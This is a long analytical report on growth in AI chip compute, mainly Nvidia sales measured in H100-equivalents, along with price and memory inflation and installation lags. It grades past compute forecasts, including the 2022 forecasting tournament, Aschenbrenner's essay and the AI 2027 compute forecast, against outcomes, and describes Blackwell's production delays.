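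Rated speed also leaves out some improvements. The B300, a later version of the B200, has the same 8-bit rating in Epoch AI's database but about 100 gigabytes more memory, which helps when running large models. Epoch AI has since built an index for inference that also counts memory and communication between chips. On that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents may therefore understate how much more inference the new chips can do.

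### Why the doubling time went from seven months to nine

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months since 2024. Its previous estimate was 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. For the earlier figure, Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate to every quarter since the start of 2022, which averaged the surge of 2023 with the slower growth before and after it. The slower rate was already visible in that data. Nvidia's quarterly sales grew 5.8-fold in a year, from about 77,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 450,000 at the end of 2023. They then grew 2.6-fold a year, reaching 2.37 million in the third quarter of 2025.

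A gap in the data may also have raised the earlier figure. The database has no figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei before the first quarter of 2024, when they provided about 25% of the computing power sold. Epoch AI thinks the effect on the growth rate is probably minimal. But including the three companies makes the total for that quarter about a third higher than the total for Nvidia and Google alone, and a jump like that in the middle of a series tends to make the fitted line steeper.

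The growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips, which counts everything sold so far, is a separate measure from both of these figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and that 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. This implies that about 13 million were added in 2025, 5 million in 2024 and fewer than 2 million in all earlier years. Old chips are such a small part of the total that Epoch AI can ignore retirements without much error.

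When growth is slower, a delay lowers a projection by less. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a three-month delay leaves 80% of the original projection, compared with 74% at the old growth rate, and a six-month delay leaves 63%, compared with 55%. A schedule discount based on the old rate would now be too large.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant. Its data also end in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of Rubin, its next chip generation, so a temporary lull between generations could look like a slowdown.

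### What a dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

The table combines Nvidia's reported compute revenue with Epoch AI's chip estimates. Epoch AI counts chips by calendar quarter, but Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so the table treats a third of each first quarter's chips as January's and includes them in the fiscal year ending that month.

| Nvidia fiscal year | Compute revenue | Chips | Revenue per chip | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per $1 million |
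|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.3 billion | 0.82 million | $13,800 | 0.30 million | 27 |
| 2024 | $38.9 billion | 1.47 million | $26,400 | 1.26 million | 32 |
| 2025 | $102.3 billion | 4.01 million | $25,500 | 3.70 million | 36 |
| 2026, first three quarters | $111.0 billion | 3.17 million | $35,000 | 6.13 million | 55 |

In fiscal 2024, the first year of the boom, compute revenue rose 3.4-fold. The number of chips rose 1.8-fold and revenue per chip 1.9-fold, so about half of the growth came from higher prices per chip. Customers paid more per chip because they had moved from the A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, to the H100, which is rated about three times as fast. Each dollar still bought about a fifth more computing power than the year before.

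The following year, spending grew because Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips; revenue per chip fell slightly. Then Blackwell arrived, and in three quarters Nvidia took in 9% more revenue than in the whole previous year. It sold 21% fewer chips, but together they provided 66% more computing power. Losing the H20, which offered little performance for its price, explains only a small part of the improvement in computing power per dollar.

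Performance per dollar roughly doubled over the whole period of just under three years. That is about 29% a year, close to Epoch AI's historical rate of 30% for AI chips. Better chips contributed about as much as additional ones, if we allow for the missing quarter of fiscal 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also finds an even split over a longer period. From 2019 to 2025, the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, which raised total performance 2.5-fold a year.

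Prices of individual chip models don't suggest inflation either. Epoch AI estimates that the average H100 price fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, and the 2025 figure includes the better H200. A B200 costs more than an H100, but only about $14,600 per H100-equivalent. The B300 is a partial exception, at about $43,000 per chip, or some $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Its buyers pay for extra memory, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

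Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, limits how much of its growth could have come from charging more for the same chips. Epoch AI puts the margin on Nvidia's AI processors at about 75%, so production costs are about a quarter of the price. If the margin had been only 50% before the boom, raising it to 75% would have doubled the price of a chip whose production costs stayed the same. Compute revenue grew ninefold from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025, so the remaining 4.5-fold increase would have come from selling more chips or chips that cost more to make.

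Nvidia's revenue also doesn't include the computing power that Google gets from its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid Broadcom about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which is rated at 0.93 H100-equivalents. That is roughly $4,400 per H100-equivalent, less than a third of the B200's price for the same rated speed. This somewhat understates Google's cost, since Google also has its own design costs. But a dollar spent on Google's chips instead of Nvidia's still buys much more rated computing power, while lowering Nvidia's revenue.

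Total budgets are an even poorer guide to compute. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that capex grew 2.6-fold from 2022 to 2025, while the computing power Nvidia sold grew about twentyfold between fiscal 2023 and the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of about two. The rest reflects larger budgets, hyperscalers shifting their spending towards AI, and purchases by other companies.

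Whether a revenue surprise became an equally large compute surprise depends on what the forecaster assumed about future chips. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 data-center revenue, for example, was 1.35 times the May 2024 consensus. Someone who took the consensus and assumed that performance per dollar would improve by 30% a year from its fiscal 2024 level would have expected about 55 H100-equivalents per $1 million, almost exactly what customers got. Their compute forecast would have been too low by the same factor of 1.35. Someone who assumed that customers would keep buying H100s at fiscal 2024 prices would have been too low by a factor of about 2.3. (Both calculations treat networking as a constant share of revenue and the year's last quarter as similar to the first three.)

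### Higher prices in the forecasts for 2026 to 2028

In forecasts made in 2026, price accounts for more of the growth in spending. Bajarin expects the number of semiconductors sold to rise 25% to 30% from 2025 to 2028, while their average price rises nearly 185% and revenue rises about 260%.

That average covers every kind of semiconductor, so it also rises when buyers choose more expensive products. At an average of about 75 cents, 2025 sales of $796 billion imply roughly a trillion chips. Selling another 10 million AI processors at $40,000 each would raise the average price by about 38 cents, or half, but increase the number of chips by only about 0.001%. Computing power would grow a great deal, but nearly all of the extra spending would appear in these statistics as a price increase. Bajarin's forecast is therefore weak evidence about what customers will pay for a given amount of compute.

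Memory is a clearer case of inflation. Bajarin's model shows combined revenue from DRAM and NAND, the two main types, rising from $230–240 billion in 2025 to $550–570 billion in 2026. Manufacturers could hardly have raised output that much in a year, so most of the increase must come from higher prices. A model published in 2024 had put the 2026 figure at $214 billion. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), a summary of research on data-center spending, names memory costs as one cause of higher capex. It also reports that buyers had moved some purchases forward to avoid price increases expected later in 2026. Such purchases raise one year's spending by reducing the next year's.

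Memory costs can greatly affect the price of an AI processor. Epoch AI puts high-bandwidth memory at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the H200's 141 gigabytes cost between $1,400 and $2,800. If memory prices doubled and Nvidia passed on only the added cost, a $28,000 chip would cost 5% to 10% more. If Nvidia instead kept its 75% margin, the price would have to rise by four times the added cost, or 20% to 40%.

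An increase of that size was reportedly one reason the investment bank Morgan Stanley raised its capex forecasts for five large US companies in July 2026, by 9% for 2027 and 10% for 2028. 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*, a short item from a Chinese technology news site, lists a rise of about 20% in the cost of AI processors among the main reasons, along with construction times that had lengthened to three years. Morgan Stanley's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* (2026) confirms the new totals of about $1.2 trillion and $1.4 trillion but doesn't mention the 20%, so the news item is the only source for that figure.

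If the item is accurate, the revision might not include any additional chips. If processors make up half of capex, a 20% increase in their price raises total spending by 10%, which is the whole revision. Longer construction can also raise spending without adding capacity. A company that wants to open 10 gigawatts of data centers a year needs 20 gigawatts under construction at any time if each site takes two years, and 30 if each takes three. When sites take longer to build, the company has to start and pay for some of that work earlier.

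Price explains much less of the growth that Morgan Stanley expects from one year to the next. The bank forecasts that hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies will spend $980 billion on AI capex, including leases, in 2026, $1.58 trillion in 2027 and $1.81 trillion in 2028, according to 张's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*. It expects the same companies to add 32 gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2027, up 48%, and 39 gigawatts in 2028, up 21%, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*. Spending per new gigawatt would then rise from about $45 billion in 2026 to $49 billion in 2027 and fall to $46 billion in 2028. Most of the growth would be in quantity, even before allowing for newer chips that do more computing per watt. FXStreet's *Morgan stanley* had also called the capex surge "a volume story more than a price story" in May 2026.

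Inflation in other equipment adds less to costs than headlines suggest. The price of gas turbines has tripled since the early 2020s, from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt. For a data center that gets all its electricity from its own turbines, the increase adds $2 billion per gigawatt, or about 4% of the 2027 cost.

By mid-2026, inflation had not cancelled out the improvement in chips. The computing power sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year, while hyperscaler capex in the third quarter was up 84%. Companies that rent their chips were worse off, because the hourly rental price of an AI processor rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI. Part of the increase in AI labs' spending on rented compute that year therefore went to higher prices rather than more computing power.

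### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI counts chips when they are ready to install, and installation takes time. It therefore uses an earlier sales total to estimate how much of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 was running. If chips take one quarter to go into service, the compute installed at the end of December equals everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million. If they take two quarters, it is about 12 million. On these assumptions, between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold would not yet have been in service, even if no project was unusually late.

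There is little direct evidence on the lag. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning revenue about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it said this happened "within weeks". Nvidia often books a sale before such a company receives the hardware, so the lag measured from Nvidia's revenue is probably longer. A specialist like CoreWeave may also install chips faster than most buyers.

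OpenAI's disclosures of its power capacity don't settle the question. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after an allowance for the lag. Because the estimate already assumes a lag, it can't be used to test how long the lag is.

The share of chips waiting to be installed also depends on how fast sales grow. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and installation takes *L* years, the share running is *g*⁻ᴸ. With a three-month lag, 76% of chips are running at threefold annual growth and 80% at 2.5-fold growth. A growing pile of uninstalled chips can therefore result from faster sales growth alone, although missing power or unfinished buildings can also cause it.

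This uncertainty is as large as many of the upside surprises. Suppose a forecaster had projected 16 million H100-equivalents of installed compute for the end of 2025. The ratio of outcome to forecast is 1.25 if we count chips sold. If we count chips running, it is 1.00 assuming a one-quarter lag and 0.75 assuming a two-quarter lag. The same projection could therefore be too low, exactly right or too high.

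## Forecasts of AI compute checked against what arrived

A schedule discount lowers a projection of compute, so the best test of it is how accurate past compute projections were. Banks' sales forecasts are a poor substitute, because a research group writing in the same month may have projected far more than the banks did.

Few people recorded forecasts of AI compute, and some of those forecasts were too low while others were too high. In 2022, forecasters who added a modest increase to the current cost of training a model were too low for 2024 by a factor of three to five. Later forecasts, which extended recent growth or added up factory capacity, came much closer on world totals, though one of them overestimated the size of the largest single cluster by a factor of two to three.

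### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risks. They worked in teams, argued in writing and could revise their answers until the end of October.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an analysis Hadshar wrote with the institute, lists the questions closest to compute. They covered how much the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, the lowest price of a fixed amount of processor speed, and how efficiently developers could train an image classifier. None covered how much computing power the world would have. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each question, and five or six of those experts specialized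 in AI.

According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has made her own forecasts, reported in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that both groups' medians for 2030 were between $100 million and $180 million. If the lower 2030 figure was the superforecasters', both groups expected growth of about 20% a year. Analysts later expected hyperscaler capex to grow at the same rate in 2024 and 2025.

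The experts' forecasts started well above the superforecasters'. Discussion narrowed the gap, mostly because the experts lowered their forecasts, which was the wrong direction. The superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount.

Both groups' forecasts were far too low. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a similar question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, for a series of years, and the first result was $178 million. If that figure holds for the end of 2024, it is 5.1 times the superforecasters' median and 3.0 times the experts'. It also exceeds $70 million, the top of the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024, and roughly equals the higher of the two groups' medians for 2030. Metaculus users did better, with a median of $127.7 million, but they could keep updating their forecasts long after the tournament closed.

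Part of the error already existed when the forecasters gave their answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in mid-2022, and Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* that the training cost around $100 million. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run as of 2023 was only $60 million, but even that equals what the experts expected for the end of 2024. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, and the largest runs publicly known to the tournament's forecasters cost about $10 million. One team wrote that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had described earlier in 2022.

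The answers on spending and price together imply a forecast of compute. The superforecasters expected a dollar to buy about 7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations in 2024. At $35 million, the largest run would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, barely more than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ usually estimated for GPT-4. Grok 3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, used roughly 4 to 5 × 10²⁶, or 16 to 20 times the implied forecast. The error is larger than the one for spending because forecasters also underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. (The price question asked about retail prices, while large buyers pay less, which accounts for some of the gap.)

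The teams wrote that they expected so little growth because training costs had been flat for several years, developers were running short of text to train on, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would hold costs down. They also pointed out that Meta and Google were cutting budgets. Hyperscaler capex did fall in 2023, but the companies spent more of it on AI chips. Some forecasters argued for higher figures because rich companies were competing to build AI products, and that competition turned out to matter more.

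Superforecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated another technology, so their low AI forecasts don't reflect a general habit of expecting little from technology. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to four AI advances that did happen, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters also expected direct air capture, the kind of physical build-out that tends to run late, to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, but it removed 0.01 million.

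### A trend that was too steep

The best-known trend in AI training compute in 2022 was far too steep, so extending past growth would not automatically have given better forecasts. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Later analyses with more data found a doubling time closer to six months, or fourfold growth a year.

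One tournament team calculated that the older trend implied a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's budget. The team was right to reject that trend, since the result was $178 million, less than a thousandth as much. But the median forecaster assumed growth far slower than either trend.

Cotra's forecast was in between. In 2020 she predicted that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025, after checking the 2018 trend against what companies such as Google could afford. Her more conservative figure was $300 million. She became slightly less confident of the $1 billion during the 2022 market downturn, then wrote in 2023 that a run would probably pass it by 2025. Companies rarely publish these costs, so it is unclear whether she was right. Her $1 billion is 5.6 times the $178 million figure, but that figure appears to be for an earlier year, and costs were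 rising quickly.

### Aschenbrenner's projections

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Its case rests largely on extending recent growth. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, and total investment to roughly double each year:

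| Quantity | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World investment in AI | About $150 billion | About $500 billion |
| AI chips shipped | 5–10 million | Tens of millions |
| Largest training cluster | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 0.1 gigawatts | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 gigawatt |
| AI's share of US electricity | 1–2% | 5% |

An audit published in June 2025 compared Aschenbrenner's essay with public data and found most of these quantities roughly on track. The essay implied $300 billion of investment for 2025, and the hyperscalers' budgets came to about $320 billion. The audit estimated that companies would ship 12 to 16 million AI chips that year, close to the 15 to 20 million it inferred from the essay. AI's power use came to 2.3% to 2.9% of US electricity, against an expected 3%.

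The audit relied heavily on plans, however. Its investment figure came from company guidance, and its power figure included electricity that companies had contracted for but were not yet using. Its chip count also looks high. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was selling a little over 4 million AI processors a year, so for the count to be right, other companies would have had to ship two to three times as many. The audit also graded the essay's projection for TSMC as met, although the essay implied that AI chips would account for a mid-teens percentage of TSMC's leading-edge wafers and the audit's own figures put the share at 6% or 7%.

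Full-year figures support the audit's conclusion on investment better than its own evidence did. The hyperscalers spent about $416 billion in 2025, or 1.39 times $300 billion, but not all of that was for AI. Counting only spending above the 2022 level, as Goldman Sachs does, gives $257 billion and a ratio of 0.86, before adding other companies' spending. Doubling Aschenbrenner's 2024 range for chips gives 10 to 20 million in 2025. Companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, which is within that range if he meant chips about as fast as the H100.

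By 2026, investment was probably ahead of the essay's projection of $500 billion. The hyperscalers' October guidance was about $730 billion, or $571 billion above the 2022 level, which is 1.1 times Aschenbrenner's figure. Morgan Stanley's forecast for AI spending, which also covers smaller cloud companies and leases, was $980 billion, or 2.0 times his figure. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) calls investment his most clearly vindicated claim. It also finds that AI revenue was well behind the $100 billion a year sketched in the essay, so companies raised their spending despite slower revenue growth than he expected.

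The power projection is harder to check. Five percent of average US electricity use is about 24 gigawatts, and Morgan Stanley's forecasts imply that cloud companies are adding about 22 gigawatts of data-center capacity worldwide in 2026 alone. That makes the projection at least plausible, although some of that capacity is outside the United States and data centers don't always draw their full rated power.

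The forecast for the largest cluster was the one that clearly missed. Aschenbrenner's growth rate implied about 300,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2025, but the largest cluster that the audit could verify had between 100,000 and 150,000. The audit attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of connecting, cooling and powering so many chips in one place, not to a shortage of chips. World supply can keep pace with a projection while the largest site falls behind it, because buyers can spread chips across many smaller sites.

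### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Romeo Dean's April 2025 forecast most closely matches the kind of projection that a schedule discount applies to. It accompanies *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

Dean reached that rate by multiplying two others. Chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean got the second figure by asking which input would run short:

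- **Wafers:** AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer production in 2023. Even if production doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% by 2027, so Dean thought wafers very unlikely to be the limit.
- **Packaging:** TSMC planned to expand capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026. It had managed about 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean assumed it would beat its plan and double capacity each year. Dean then divided by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make.
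- **High-bandwidth memory:** SK Hynix projected 1.6-fold growth in demand. Dean again assumed a doubling and divided by 1.2, because taller stacks are harder to produce.

Dean raised the suppliers' figures because they had recently proved too low, then lowered the result to allow for manufacturing difficulty. The two adjustments nearly cancelled out, giving 1.65 compared with the suppliers' 1.6.

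Dean's forecast and Epoch AI's estimates use equivalent units for the H100 and for any other chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Dean measures a chip by its total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and gives the H100 about 15,800. Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which works out to 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance, such as Nvidia's H20, but this makes only a small difference because slow chips add little to the total.

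| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 5 million | About 5 million | 1.0 |
| Total, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 7 million | 0.8 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million | 1.2 |
| Total, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million | 1.1 |
| Added in 2026 | 25 million | About 32 million, if growth holds | 1.3 |
| Total, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 52 million, if growth holds | 1.3 |

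The year 2024 was over when Dean wrote, so the 2024 rows compare two estimates of the past. Dean started from a higher total than Epoch AI now gives. Applying Dean's forecast growth for 2025 to Epoch AI's starting point would have given about 15 million by the end of the year, and a ratio of 1.35 instead of 1.1. The 2026 rows assume that sales grow 2.5-fold over the year, the rate Epoch AI measured up to July.

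A ratio of 1.1 or 1.2 could be measurement error, and it also represents only a short lead in time. The world's compute was roughly tripling each year, so a total 11% above forecast is a little over one month ahead of schedule. A ratio of 1.3 at the end of 2026 would be about three and a half months ahead.

These comparisons count chips sold, which is the fairer measure because Dean derived the total from chip production. Probably only 12 to 16 million chips were running at the end of 2025, or 0.7 to 0.9 times Dean's 18 million. A reader who took "available" compute to mean chips already running would therefore have expected too much.

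Dean's forecast for 2025 seems to have been too low mostly because of its allowance for manufacturing difficulty. Without that allowance, Dean's method has production doubling and chips improving 1.35-fold, so the compute added each year grows 2.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that companies added 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. The exact match is partly luck, given the error margins and only one year of data. Dean also misjudged which input would run short. By January 2026, cloud companies were calling wafers the main bottleneck.

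Dean's spending forecast was about as accurate for 2025 and perhaps less accurate for 2026. Dean forecast $400 billion of AI data-center spending in 2025, close to the hyperscalers' $416 billion. The forecast for 2026 was $600 billion. The hyperscalers' guidance is 1.2 times that, and Morgan Stanley's wider total is 1.6 times. Rising prices in 2026 may explain part of the gap.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found compute growth mostly on pace, while progress across all the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. Within compute, the largest training run may have been an exception. The group's best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, total compute kept up with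 the forecast better than the largest single use of it did, as with Aschenbrenner's projections.

### Did extending past growth work better?

The table below collects the forecasts. Where an outcome depends on what counts as AI spending, it gives the range.

| Date | Forecaster and method | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra: past trend, checked against company budgets | Costliest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | No firm figure | – |
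| October 2022 | Superforecasters: mostly current cost plus a modest increase | Costliest run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $178 million | 5.1 |
| October 2022 | Experts: similar | Costliest run by end of 2024 | $60 million | $178 million | 3.0 |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: recent growth extended | Largest cluster, mid-2025 | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000–150,000 | 0.3–0.5 |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: same | AI chips, 2025 | 10–20 million | About 13 million H100-equivalents | 0.7–1.3 |
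| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: same | AI investment, 2025 | $300 billion | $257–416 billion | 0.9–1.4 |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: same | AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | $571–980 billion expected | 1.1–2.0 |
| April 2025 | Dean: supply limits | World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million | 1.1 |
| April 2025 | Dean: same | World compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | About 52 million expected | 1.3 |

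The forecasts of modest growth did worst, but they were also made earlier. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas Aschenbrenner and Dean wrote after Nvidia's sales had started growing rapidly. Some of the later forecasters' advantage must come from having more information rather than from better reasoning.

A simple test on Nvidia's sales removes that advantage by applying two rules to the same data at the same time. The first rule assumes that the computing power Nvidia sells will grow as fast as it did the year before. The second assumes a return to normal, where spending grows 20%, as analysts expected of capex, and computing power per dollar grows 30%, its historical rate, for combined growth of 56%. The amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's estimates.

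| Nvidia fiscal year | Sold | Last year's growth repeated | Ratio | Return to normal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | About 8.5 | 10.9 | 0.78 | 5.8 | 1.5 |

(The 2026 figure assumes that sales in the last quarter matched those in the third, so it is probably a little low.)

Forecasts that repeated the previous year's growth rate came closer both times than forecasts that assumed a return to normal growth. They were still too high, and lowering them by 20% to 30% would have improved them. The forecasts that assumed a return to normal were already too low, so any reduction would have made them worse. Repeating the previous year's growth gave forecasts that were too high because growth was slowing from the extreme pace of 2023, not because of the planning fallacy. Neither method is likely to have predicted the start of the boom, when the computing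 power Nvidia sold rose more than fourfold in a year.

The tournament's wider results also favor simple extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. However, many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, where such rules are almost bound to do well. AI compute changes quickly, so the result applies to it only partly.

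Extrapolation also gives forecasts that are too low when growth speeds up. A survey for 2025 asked 421 people, most of whom expected rapid AI progress, to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. Epoch AI found from their comments that many assumed it would double or triple. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. Some of the gap arose because the survey's starting figure was several months old, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

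### How few forecasts there are

Dean's is the only forecast in the table that directly predicts the world's total computing power, and only one of the years it covers is complete. More than a quarter of that year had already passed when Dean wrote in April. Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether training can keep scaling makes projections for 2030, so it can't be checked yet. The remaining forecasts are about money, numbers of chips, or the largest run or cluster. All of them cover the same boom, so they are closer to one repeated test than to several independent tests.

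The forecasts that people still discuss are not a random sample either. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, points out that most of its competitors' year-ahead commentary is never checked. Its own record was 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027* drew audits partly because they were bold and events had not plainly refuted them. If chip sales had collapsed in 2024, fewer people would have graded them. The *Two Year Scorecard* adds that precise claims are the easiest to grade, which favors figures such as investment over vaguer predictions.

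The tournament is less exposed to this problem because its organizers set the questions in advance and recorded every answer. But its forecasts of training costs get attention mainly because they missed by so much. Someone who collected only famous forecasts could therefore overstate both how well extrapolation works and how badly cautious forecasters do.

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 will be a better test because its horizon is almost three years. If the total reaches 52 million at the end of 2026, companies would need to add 48 million in 2027 to match the forecast, about 1.5 times what they are on course to add in 2026. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the total would pass 100 million around September 2027, roughly four months early.

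## Late and early hardware projects in the same years

At the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI chips was about a month ahead of Dean's forecast, even though several of the projects behind that total were late. Nvidia had to redesign part of its Blackwell chip and then struggled to build the large systems that hold it. Cloud companies waited for buildings and electricity. Totals still beat forecasts because customers ordered more than expected and could often buy something else while they waited.

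### Blackwell's design fix

Nvidia had said that Blackwell would start shipping in the second half of 2024. In August 2024 it disclosed a change to the chip's mask, the stencil used to print circuits onto silicon, to raise the share of usable chips. It still expected to ship in the fourth quarter, late in the announced range (Fortune, 2024). Press reports earlier in August had put the delay at three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*.

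Kress said the production ramp was scheduled for the fourth quarter and forecast "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue in that quarter (quoted in The Next Platform, 2024). Nvidia's fourth quarter ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025, so the company could meet this forecast even if it shipped many of the chips after the end of 2024.

*Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) identifies packaging as the main cause. Each Blackwell processor consists of two large pieces of silicon that exchange 10 terabytes of data a second. Nvidia connected them with CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS that embeds small silicon bridges in an organic layer instead of resting everything on one slab of silicon. No chip had used CoWoS-L in high volume before. The materials expand by different amounts as they warm up, which can warp the package, and the bridges must be placed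 precisely. Nvidia reportedly had to redesign the bridges and the top layers of wiring on the chip. TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity and was still converting its older packaging lines.

Patel and colleagues expected the problems to reduce volumes more than they delayed the first shipments, and that is roughly what happened. Nvidia shipped only 13,000 Blackwell samples in the quarter to October 2024, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Blackwell revenue in the following quarter was $11 billion, which corresponds to about 300,000 chips. Nvidia and TSMC had been aiming for more than a million a quarter, though perhaps not that soon. But $11 billion was well above the "several billion" that Nvidia had forecast in August, so Blackwell was an upside surprise relative to its revised schedule, even though it was late relative to the original one.

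Revenue from older chips more than made up for the shortfall. Sales of the H200, an improved H100, rose to more than $10 billion in the October 2024 quarter, and Nvidia's total revenue beat its guidance by 8%. Nvidia could sell more of these chips because TSMC had spent two years expanding the older kind of packaging they use, so problems with the new kind did not stop those sales.

Older chips filled less of the gap in computing power than in revenue. At the average prices Epoch AI estimates for 2025, $10 billion buys about 390,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in H100s and H200s, or about 685,000 in B200s. A customer who spent a Blackwell budget on older chips therefore got computing power sooner but little more than half as much of it, as rated, and this loss does not show up in Nvidia's revenue.

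### The slow start of full-rack systems

Nvidia's main Blackwell product was a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 processors so that they work almost like one very large chip. It needs liquid cooling and draws about 125 kilowatts, whereas most data centers were built for 12 to 20 kilowatts a rack. Suppliers ran into overheating, leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. They did not begin shipping racks until the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*.

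In January 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had all cut back their orders for GB200 racks. According to TechPowerUp's account of the same report, Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but its customer OpenAI asked for older Hopper chips instead because the racks were late.

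Analysts had forecast that 50,000 to 80,000 of these racks would ship in 2025. They then cut the range to 25,000 to 35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*. In December, Morgan Stanley estimated the year's shipments at 27,300, including the newer GB300 version, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025). That is 34% to 55% of the first forecast.

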